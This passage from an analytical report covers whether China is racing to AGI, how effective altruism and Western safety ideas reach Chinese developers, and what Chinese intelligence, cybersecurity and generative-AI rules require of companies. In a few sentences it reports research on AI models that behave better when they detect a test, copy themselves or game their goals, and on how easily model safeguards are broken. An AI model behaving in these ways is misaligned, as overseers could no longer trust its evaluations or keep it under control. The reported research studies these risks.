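The argument is much weaker on the national leadership. It relies on Xi urging scientists in 2018 to venture into AI's uncharted zones, and telling the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the initiative and win the advantage. Xi could have used the same language about other technologies, such as batteries. The Jamestown article concedes that he did not use the term AGI in 2018. It calls parts of the AI Plus initiative "AGI-adjacent", but that label is the article's own. It also cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, but that meeting discussed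 通用大模型, the general-purpose models that companies already sell.

The same ministry did name AGI as a focus of an earlier funding round, according to ChinaTalk's Skeptic. The projects were to set up data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, and the ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse.

### CSET's argument about the Chinese term

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think this attention to translation is misplaced. In an interview with Kuo for The Diplomat, they listed myths about Chinese AGI, the first being that the Chinese term means something different from the English one. They said that Pei Wang, a colleague of the researcher who popularised "AGI", proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. Their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers used the two terms interchangeably, often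 with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They concluded that both sides were "talking the same endgame".

This claim is about vocabulary and the ultimate goal. It does not imply that Beijing is hurrying to reach AGI or expects to get there the way OpenAI does, and Hannas and Chang themselves say that China's approach to AI differs in major ways. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), which they wrote with two colleagues, documents the view of many senior Chinese scientists that it is unwise to rely on language models as the only route to AGI.

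CSET has also published the opposite view of the term, in a note to its translation of *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by the Beijing institute's director, Song-Chun Zhu. The translator says that Chinese writers who use the phrase usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition.

Both may be right about different writers. A computer scientist who adds "AGI" in brackets means the international concept, while a city official drafting a subsidy scheme may just mean large models. It is safest to look for a definition, as in Wu's talk, or a contrast with ordinary models, as in the Five-Year Plan, and to leave the question open where there is neither.

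In January 2025, the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* by Rong and Hu, who both work at China's National Defense University. Hu designed the military's first large computer wargaming system. *Reflections* is a military text that makes clear what it means by AGI. It spells out the Chinese term once, then uses the English acronym for an intelligence on a par with humans. Rong and Hu argue that AGI would disrupt warfare far more than earlier technologies did, and that China must learn to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with it. The essay's English translator found no visible follow-up in later military writing. It is one opinion piece and doesn't set policy, but it makes it hard to argue that AGI in the American sense is foreign to Chinese strategists. Outsiders see less of China's defence sector than of any other area, and Seán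 Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and a leading critic of the race story, has acknowledged having no view into it.

### What Beijing does

Chan puts more weight on three things a government sprinting to AGI would probably do. It would import as many Nvidia chips as it could, but Beijing has limited purchases of the H200 to protect China's own chipmakers. It would concentrate computing power, but there is no sign that the state is taking over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres. And it would keep the best models secret, but Beijing encourages companies to publish theirs.

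The chip limits are the most informative of the three. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would hardly reject the best available hardware to help domestic suppliers. One that expected AGI in fifteen years might well do so, because it would want its own chips by then. The limits are therefore strong evidence that the government is not rushing to build AGI, but they are almost no evidence against AGI being a long-term goal.

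The other two tests are less useful. The American government would also fail the first of them, because it has not taken over Microsoft's data centres, yet people readily describe the United States as racing because its companies are. Even on chips, the American record is mixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, which is odd for a government that believes the race will decide everything.

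As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues saw no clear sign in China's public statements or conduct that it was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The available evidence supports that judgement about the government, but it is not enough to establish what Alibaba or DeepSeek is doing.

### One race, several races or a different goal

Much of the disagreement among experts comes from treating the companies and the government as one. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that the race is between American companies, which use the spectre of Chinese AGI to justify it. Their evidence is mostly about the state: sceptical policy advisers, plans centred on adoption, and no sign of a Manhattan Project. They are largely right about the state, although the Five-Year Plan has since included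 AGI. But their title refers to China as a whole, and the essay does not address what Liang or Yang had already said. Wu gave his talk on superintelligence later the same month.

In the Brookings commentary, Chan argues that Chinese developers are competing in other areas, namely efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars, phones and robots. There is plenty of evidence for all three. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and several Chinese companies sell phones whose AI assistants can operate apps.

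These races do not necessarily replace the one to AGI. A lab with few chips has to use them efficiently whatever it is trying to build, so DeepSeek's efficiency is consistent with pursuing either AGI or cheap chatbots. The commentary says that Chinese developers discuss AGI less and names Liang and Wu as exceptions, but in the newsletter Chan says that many of China's top private-sector AI leaders talk about pursuing AGI "quite frequently". The newsletter names more people and is the better guide. Chan was also the lead author of *Full Stack*, a RAND report that reaches similar conclusions about Chinese policymakers. The argument in the newsletter, the commentary, the RAND report and the congressional testimony therefore comes mostly from one well-informed analyst.

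Qian asks what Chinese researchers think AGI is. A common view at American labs is that AI agents will learn to write code and do research, then build their own successors. Many Chinese scientists instead imagine a model that learns from images and sound as well as text, predicts how its surroundings will respond to what it does, and then acts through a robot body. The results become new training data. Zhang Peng of Zhipu has described such a loop, and Wu argues that AI cannot keep improving on a fixed stock of human writing. Since robots learn more slowly than software, people who imagine AGI this way have less reason to expect a sudden breakthrough.

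Qian suggests that scarcity helped produce this theory. Researchers short of computing power but surrounded by robot factories have an incentive to believe that robots matter more, just as American labs with plenty of chips have an incentive to believe that computing power does. The theory fits scientists at state-backed institutes better than the leading start-ups. Qian writes that DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots and that Zhipu treats coding agents as central.

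Qian also offers some evidence on who influences whom. Scientists were calling for embodied AI and for combining general with specialised models before both appeared in the Five-Year Plan, and one AGI-minded professor, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. This looks more like researchers persuading officials than officials giving orders. The Jamestown article instead describes companies aligning themselves with national directives, but Alibaba named AGI as its ultimate goal months before the AI Plus initiative came out. The order of events is not conclusive, since the Politburo had already endorsed 通用人工智能 in 2023, and officials may choose to listen to scientists who already agree with them.

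### The converse error

At a Washington event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI had not done more to destabilise relations with China. In a clear case of mirror-imaging, he said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard what American labs were predicting, he would find their lead nearly intolerable. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) uses Krejsa's question to show how far apart Washington and Beijing are.

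People who avoid mirror-imaging may make the opposite mistake and assume that Chinese developers must want something different from American ones. They usually reason that Chinese companies care about using AI in factories and hospitals because the Chinese government does. This assumes that the companies want whatever the government wants, which is a mild form of the blanket state-control assumption. If an American chief executive had given Wu's talk, people would readily have said that the company was pursuing AGI.

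A Chinese company can also do much of what American labs do without talking about AGI. In February 2026, MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Its Chinese peers regard it as a purely commercial company, although its founder speaks of AGI. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian says that on most technical readings both were attempting the self-improvement that American labs talk about, but neither used the term. Automating programming is profitable whether or not anyone believes in AGI, so this work is weak evidence of motive, though motive may not matter much to someone worried about capability.

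### Who gains from the race story in Washington

In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts the episode and describes who has told the same story since, and what they wanted.

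Palantir and Scale AI, which wanted contracts, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence deals in the same period. Other companies wanted to avoid regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. Lehane's proposals, which OpenAI submitted to the White House in 2025, mentioned China more than thirty times and gave competition with it as a reason to build data centres faster and relax copyright rules. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they say would help China gain AI superiority.

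The host of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) says the Trump administration often cites the AI race to explain its push for more energy production and fewer limits on AI companies.

Companies that benefit from the claim that America is competing with China over AI may still be right, and they disagree about policy. Anthropic cites the competition to argue for tighter chip export controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The claim is so widely accepted in Washington that lobbyists rarely dispute it and argue instead about which policies should follow.

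Its critics have commitments of their own. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want more cooperation with China on AI risks, a position that is easier to defend if China is not racing. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article and Ó hÉigeartaigh's work are not independent sources. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, funded work at CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that the article says helped shape the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI.

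Some Chinese AI researchers, like American companies, use AGI to ask their government for support. According to CSET, Zhu told high-level Chinese state bodies that his AGI project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Qian finds Chinese laboratories presenting AGI research as a contribution to the AI Plus initiative. An American analyst who treats such a pitch as national policy makes the same mistake as a Chinese analyst who treats Altman's 2017 claim as an intelligence finding.

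### How the story could become true

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing to build AGI now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. Each government would be reacting to what it thinks the other is doing. Washington restricts chips because it fears Chinese AGI. Beijing concludes from the restrictions that AGI must be worth having, or at least that it must not let Washington have it alone. Its response then seems to confirm Washington's fear. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar snowball effect already under way in technology controls, with a cornered China looking for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

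There is little evidence that this has happened with AGI itself. Rong and Hu's worry about a surprise attack shows that at least two Chinese military thinkers have considered the danger of an enemy getting AGI first. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. The new sentence in the Five-Year Plan might respond to American talk of a race, but Qian's explanation, that Chinese scientists had been lobbying for it, fits the wording better.

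If the danger is real, any finding that China is not racing could go out of date quickly. Chan and ChinaTalk's editors have both said what signs would change their minds: the state pulling computing power into a few large centres, a rush to import foreign chips, a change of tone in leaders' statements, or a turn away from open models. The turn away from open models would be the easiest to misread, because a company may stop releasing its models openly either because Beijing has told it to guard a national secret or because its investors want a return.

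## Whether effective altruism and Western safety ideas shape Chinese developers

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Its donors have funded much of the Western research on catastrophic AI risk and helped build two of the leading American labs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest foundation, promised OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two later directors with ties to EA, voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week and they left. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Several of Anthropic's founders and early employees came from EA circles, although the company does not call itself an EA organisation.

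Effective altruism mattered much less at Meta or xAI than at OpenAI and Anthropic, where some people who took the possibility of extinction seriously also had money or votes to act on it. Assuming without evidence that DeepSeek has a similar faction is mirror-imaging.

### The same channels in China

No Chinese developer is known to have an investor or director comparable to Tallinn or Karnofsky, or a founder who identifies with EA.

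Private donors also seem to play a small part outside the companies. *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode sponsored by Anthropic, reports on its host's two-week visit in July 2026. He found no Chinese counterpart to the American nonprofits in which a few eccentrics persuade a rich patron to fund an unpopular idea for a decade. People with ordinary academic careers do that work at universities instead. One professor who publishes on AI safety told him that colleagues did not trade estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, and wondered whether Americans really did. Some private money may still reach independent researchers, but EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that the available donation figures do not show how much.

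Effective altruists have tried to send people to work at Chinese AI companies. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the movement's main careers charity, 80,000 Hours, suggests safety jobs at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team, among others. It also warns that a recruit might merely speed up the technology. The guide estimated that in 2021 only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on coordination between China and the West on AI safety, so there were few people who could have brought the movement's ideas into Chinese labs.

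Books reached China more easily. A Chinese edition of *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, came out in 2015. Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and several colleagues drew on Bostrom in a 2021 paper on technical responses to the risks of AGI, published in a Chinese engineering journal. Huang led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, and Gao had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. Their paper shows that well-connected Chinese scientists were reading an author central to EA's thinking about AI, but not that they were interested in the movement.

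Student groups and online communities seem to have achieved little. In 2023, people who knew China discussed the problem on English-language AI safety forums. According to the most pessimistic account, Chinese EA forums consisted mostly of expatriates translating Western ideas, only one group in the country did technical alignment work, and many Chinese people thought it childish to want to change the world. Others disagreed, and one mentioned an interview about AI safety that had more than 100,000 views on WeChat.

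The pessimistic account came with a forecast that China would still have no AI safety field five years later, which soon proved wrong. By May 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on frontier safety, counted 11 key research groups and nearly 15 papers a month. In April 2026, it counted 57 papers. The critics were closer to right in saying that Chinese researchers could take up AI safety without taking up EA.

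### Scientists, an association and Concordia

Some of China's most senior computer scientists have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, helps convene dialogues at which Chinese and Western experts have issued similar warnings. These warnings were not just a show for foreigners. At a 2024 conference in Shanghai, Yao said that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

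The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement, has received grants from Open Philanthropy. EA money therefore helped produce a text that Chinese scientists signed, which is a real but indirect influence. But a signature shows only that someone agreed with the statement, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Chinese researchers had begun discussing catastrophic risk by the late 2010s.

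Their paper describes these scientists' role in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In June 2024 Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the American Future of Life Institute, raised the idea of such an institute at a BAAI conference, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. That September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a very similar network, which may be why 80,000 Hours dates the association to 2024. The association launched publicly in Paris in February 2025.

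CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three researchers, adds that an NDRC official confirmed that the government backs it. But the association does not test models itself and has no power over companies. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues conclude that its leading experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe, and that the government probably supports them mainly because it wants a place in international discussions.

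Concordia comes closest to a Western safety nonprofit. It publishes a risk monitor, in Chinese and English, that scores 47 frontier models on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Concordia also worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory on a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025. The framework is the main Chinese example of a type of document Western labs now commonly issue.

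### Published policies and outside scores

A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Zhipu promised to publish one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and MiniMax and the start-up 01.AI did the same in Paris in February 2025. None of the three had done so by summer 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, also found no published framework at Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. No Chinese company is therefore known to have published one, although the index did not cover Moonshot, Tencent or ByteDance.

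The institute asked seven experts, including Zeng Yi, to grade nine companies. These are some of the results, with the overall score on a scale from 0 to 4.3:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | D+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | F |
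| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, such as unsafe answers and poor privacy, but worse on frameworks. One would expect this of companies whose regulator cares most about what users see, and the reviewers also attributed the Chinese ratings largely to the regulatory environment.

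The index partly measures agreement with a Western, and specifically American, idea of a responsible lab. It awards credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. It also criticises Chinese companies for leaving safety standards to the government. The Cognitive Revolution's host suspects that the companies and the government both consider this arrangement proper, and that a company might seem to be overstepping if it published its own standard.

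Tests of the models' behaviour avoid this objection, and they also rank the Chinese companies lower. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI found the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic hardest to break, those of Gemini and Grok easier, and those of Chinese models easiest. Concordia's own monitor ranks them in the same order. The gap in safeguards between American and Chinese models is much smaller if one leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

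### What best explains the safety work

Content regulation explains most of what the companies do. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require safety assessments that focus mainly on politically sensitive output. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports CAICT's finding that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Concordia's Ng pointed out that regulators could widen these assessments by simply asking developers to add tests of whether their models would help with biological weapons.

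Chinese researchers have published papers on whether models behave better when they detect a test and whether they can copy themselves. A company worried only about the censor would have little reason to study the first question. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, supervised a paper that cites a Western research programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, in its opening paragraph. His laboratory also ran its risk evaluations on software from the British AI safety institute. The similar topics and tools strongly suggest scientific exchange.

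State-linked academics give this research some influence on policy. Zhou chairs an official standards group on AI safety whose vice-chairs come from the public security ministry's research institute and state testing bodies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But most of the research groups are at universities and state laboratories, so their papers are weak evidence of what DeepSeek or Moonshot prioritize.

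Foreign customers could plausibly influence Chinese developers, but there is little evidence that they do. Zhipu and MiniMax both want business abroad, and a pledge at an international summit is good publicity. If buyers had insisted on the promised frameworks, though, the companies would probably have published them by now.

EA ideas, too, reach China mostly through scientific exchange. When Tsinghua launched an AI safety hub in July 2026, speakers named Constellation in Berkeley as a model and credited Apollo Research and Redwood Research in their slides. Open Philanthropy has funded all three. A Chinese student who has never heard of EA can therefore learn methods that EA donors paid to develop. EA has indirectly influenced some Chinese safety research in this way, but there is no good evidence that it shapes decisions at Chinese companies.

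### Why foreign money could backfire

Chinese law makes it difficult to strengthen that influence through direct funding, since foreign nonprofits must register with the police or file their activities before they can operate in the country or fund Chinese groups. The political problem is worse. If a Chinese researcher took money from Open Philanthropy, which also funded work at CSET and RAND, and then called for slower development, opponents could easily reply that Americans were restricting China's chips while paying Chinese scientists to recommend restraint. That reply would do damage even if the researcher had held the same view for years.

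The US government is suspicious too. It put BAAI on the Entity List in March 2025, and 80,000 Hours warns that close ties to China can prevent Americans from holding a security clearance. Published papers and open-source testing tools carry less risk, because a Chinese laboratory can use them without taking on obligations to a foreign backer.

### Two ways to misread Chinese safety work

A lab can care about safety without any EA influence. Alibaba published a report in 2025 on its alignment methods and its attempts to break its own models. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, new limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi, and DeepSeek's work to stop AI agents from gaming their goals. A company can want practical measures like these against misuse and misbehaviour for the sake of its reputation or its customers, without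 having any theory about extinction. A team with "safety" in its name may also work mostly on other things. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that mostly finds, cleans and generates training data.

A company's roots in effective altruism don't guarantee restraint either. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, has weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on its own if its models approach certain dangers.

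The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for anything from data leaks to political stability, so an official statement about safety is not necessarily a warning about runaway AI. In July 2024, the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, though a provincial official later interpreted the same goal as including "frontier safety technology". *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that addresses data leaks and false answers.

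The Western worry does appear in some recent texts. In September 2026 TC260, a national standards committee working under the Cyberspace Administration, issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. Its preface says that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively and raises the question of whether its speed and direction will escape human prediction and control. That sentence is hard to read as a euphemism for censorship. But the same document calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, and CAICT has ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority that deserves long-term monitoring.

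Chinese experts who worry about AI risks may still reject the solutions Western experts propose. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who speaks for CnAISDA, answers the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's warnings about open-source models by arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for a worldwide slowdown, an analyst at the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reported the remark in the same month that the standards committee published its warning about self-improving AI.

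## What Chinese law and party rules require of AI companies

People who argue that Beijing controls China's AI companies usually cite the National Intelligence Law first. They also point to the Party organisations inside companies and, when the subject is chatbots, to the 2023 measures on generative AI. These rules impose quite different duties, and only the 2023 measures were written specifically for AI.

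### The National Intelligence Law

Critics of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) rely mostly on Article 7, which obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand this help, and Article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention or criminal prosecution.

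Article 8, which gets much less attention, requires the agencies to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers, and Article 27 allows anyone to report them if they do.

The National Intelligence Law does not define "intelligence work". Article 11, summarised in English by China Justice Observer (2020), requires the intelligence agencies to gather information on harmful acts by foreigners and people working with them, which sounds like counter-espionage. But Tanner (2017), an American specialist in Chinese law enforcement, notes in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that Article 2 ties intelligence work to Xi's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which could include economic, technological and cultural matters. Tanner adds that the drafters did not distinguish obstructing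 the agencies from failing to help them.

A May 2017 draft of the law listed enterprises among those required to help, but the final text says only "organisations". Tanner saw the deletion as a concession, though one that might do little for companies. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish brief on the law, thinks the drafters chose a general word to cover every kind of organisation. The deletion fits both explanations, so it is not evidence for either. Both writers think officials can still demand help from people in companies.

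### The dispute over what the law requires

On the broad reading, a company must help whenever an intelligence agency asks. Tanner found nothing in the law that authorises anyone to refuse. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, took the same view when it barred carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei equipment. It concluded in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) that Beijing could use the law to make even Huawei's American subsidiary take part in espionage. Some Chinese lawyers agree that companies have this duty. Yang's *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (2019) quotes Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, as saying that Huawei "cannot refuse".

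The main statement of the narrow reading is a 37-page opinion that Huawei commissioned from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted to the FCC. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law empowers officials to demand a backdoor (a hidden way into a network), that agents may not make a company act against its legitimate interests, and that the intelligence law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. Clifford Chance, a London law firm, called the analysis sound but noted that the firm was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania also largely supported Huawei's position, according to a blog post by Donald Clarke reproduced in *Huawei* (2019).

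Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, rejects the Zhong Lun opinion whatever the law's wording because, he says, Chinese courts "are an arm of the state" and are not meant to check it. As Reynolds summarizes his argument in *US Legal Expert*, Huawei's lawyers might be right about the letter of the law, but it does not bind the state. Clarke also thinks the argument about foreign subsidiaries fails, because the Chinese parent must obey the authorities and a wholly owned subsidiary must obey its parent. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* likewise describes refusal as "all but impossible" regardless of how the law is worded, and points out that Huawei's supposedly independent advice came from a Party member.

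If Clarke is right, Article 8 protects nobody, but Article 7 adds little to what the state could already do. Carlsson accepts both conclusions. She thinks the duty to help comes from power relations and custom, and that the law changed nothing in practice for Chinese citizens. *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, an analysis published by Canada's intelligence service, similarly finds that the law codified existing practice. In 2005, twelve years before the law, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo handed over information about his emails.

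Huawei's side replied that a company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Law if officials tried to force it to install spyware, and pointed to a public court directory with millions of cases in which firms had challenged acts of the state. The directory is good evidence that Chinese companies sue officials, but not that they could bring, let alone win, a case against an intelligence agency. A partner at a Chinese firm told Yang that no such case existed and that China "does not have such a litigation path".

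Huawei also says that no government has ever asked it to do intelligence work, a claim that Hoffman and Kania quote in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (2018). The denial may be true, but it is almost worthless as evidence because Article 7 requires secrecy, so a company that had received such a request would probably say the same thing.

People who quote Article 7 as proof of control and people who quote Article 8 as proof of protection both assume that a court would apply the text much as an American court applies a statute, which is a mild form of mirror-imaging. American law can also compel companies. The difference is that Microsoft could openly fight a government demand for data it stored in Dublin, and it won on appeal. The United States then passed a law requiring companies to hand over data stored abroad.

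### Which companies the law covers

The intelligence law is a poor basis for distinguishing Chinese companies from foreign ones. Carlsson finds that it covers every organisation on Chinese territory, including local branches of foreign firms. The US counterintelligence centre warned American businesses that Chinese laws might compel their Chinese employees to assist intelligence work (NCSC, 2023).

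A company's headquarters still matters. Carlsson thinks the duty extends to the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent but not to the foreign parent of a Chinese branch. Foreign companies can also leave China. The FCC gives the example of Google, which closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 after officials pressed it to censor results. Leaving would be much harder for DeepSeek, whose founder, staff and offices are in China.

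For an AI company that keeps users' conversations on Chinese servers, the Cybersecurity Law may matter more than Article 7. Tanner says it gives officials far more specific authority over corporate networks and the data that companies must store in China. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that upheld the law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok, went further, saying the Cybersecurity Law requires "full access" to companies' data. Article 3 of the amended *Cybersecurity Law* (2026) also places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership.

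### Party organisations inside companies

Party rules require a company with three or more Party members among its employees to set up a Party organisation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Chinese Government’s Evolving Control of the Nonstate Sector* describes this as offering the Party a seat at the table. The Party has about 100 million members, so almost any sizeable company will meet the threshold. Merely having a Party organisation therefore hardly distinguishes one AI company from another.

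The Party committee's membership may be more informative. According to evidence the American government gave the D.C. Circuit, ByteDance's committee had at least 138 members at the Beijing office in 2022, including senior managers, and was led by the company's chief editor. The government argued that the Party could use the committee to "exert its will on the company". A committee led by the chief editor would be well placed to pass on instructions about content. It is less obvious that the committee would choose ByteDance's chips or decide how to train its models, though the managers on it might have a say in both.

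Huawei told the FCC that every company operating in China, including foreign ones, must have a Party committee. This did not reassure the FCC, because many Western companies had complained of such committees "guiding" their Chinese affiliates, and it expected a Chinese company to be more susceptible to this influence. But the FCC's argument doesn't establish what the committees do. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission agrees with Johnson that outsiders may be unable to tell, because the Party does not face the legal constraints that bind ministries.

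The Commission also argues that the government often has more power to direct companies than knowledge of what they are doing. It says the Chinese economy has grown too complex for the old channels of supervision, and that the Party is expanding its presence in companies partly to learn what they are doing. On this account, a company's Party committee reports to officials as well as passing on their wishes. Officials who need a committee to find out what a company is planning are unlikely to have made all of those plans themselves.

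Chinese corporate law also requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", which the Commission understands to include taking part in national development goals. This is about as close as these general rules come to specifying what a company should build, and a chatbot, a factory robot or a weather model could satisfy it equally well.

### The 2023 measures on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration had written rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Some were too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". Others led platforms to add a way to switch off personalised recommendations and to register their algorithms with the regulator. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how the regulator adapted that registry for generative AI.

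In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and output. Singer and Sheehan call this effectively impossible. A language model learns from more text than anyone could check, and it sometimes produces false statements even when its sources are accurate.

Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes to the draft. Baidu, which had opened its Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft came out, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final Interim Measures appeared in July 2023 and took effect on 15 August.

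| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers must ensure that it is true and accurate | Developers must take effective steps to improve its truth and accuracy |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Models not offered to the public in mainland China | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
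| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service offered to the public | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must uphold "core socialist values" |

The exemption lets a lab develop a model without completing the filing procedure for public services. But a chatbot for the general public normally counts as able to shape opinion, so a company that wants to sell one in China still has to assess it and file with the regulator. Singer and Sheehan consider the final system still highly burdensome, though later technical standards made it clearer to developers how to comply. The Cyberspace Administration also audited how models answered politically sensitive questions. Only tests of the models can show how closely their answers follow the rules.

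### Whether rules flow only downwards

The changes in 2023 are strong evidence that Beijing does not simply dictate rules to companies. Singer and Sheehan describe the criticism of the draft as unprecedented and find many of the experts' suggestions in the final text.

The government was also divided. The NDRC, the economic planning body, signed the final measures second, after the Cyberspace Administration and ahead of five other agencies. Signature order is a rough guide to influence in Chinese government, and Singer and Sheehan interpret the NDRC's place as a sign that economic growth was becoming a higher priority relative to control. A company with a complaint could hope that one part of the state would side with it against another.

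But the leadership may have wanted looser rules anyway. Growth was weak, American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips, and ChatGPT had just shown that Chinese developers were behind. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens its control of technology when it feels vulnerable and tightens it when it feels strong. If so, Beijing was already inclined to loosen the rules when Baidu pushed for it. A general wish for growth would not have determined which clauses to change, though, and the scholars and companies seem to have had real influence on that choice.

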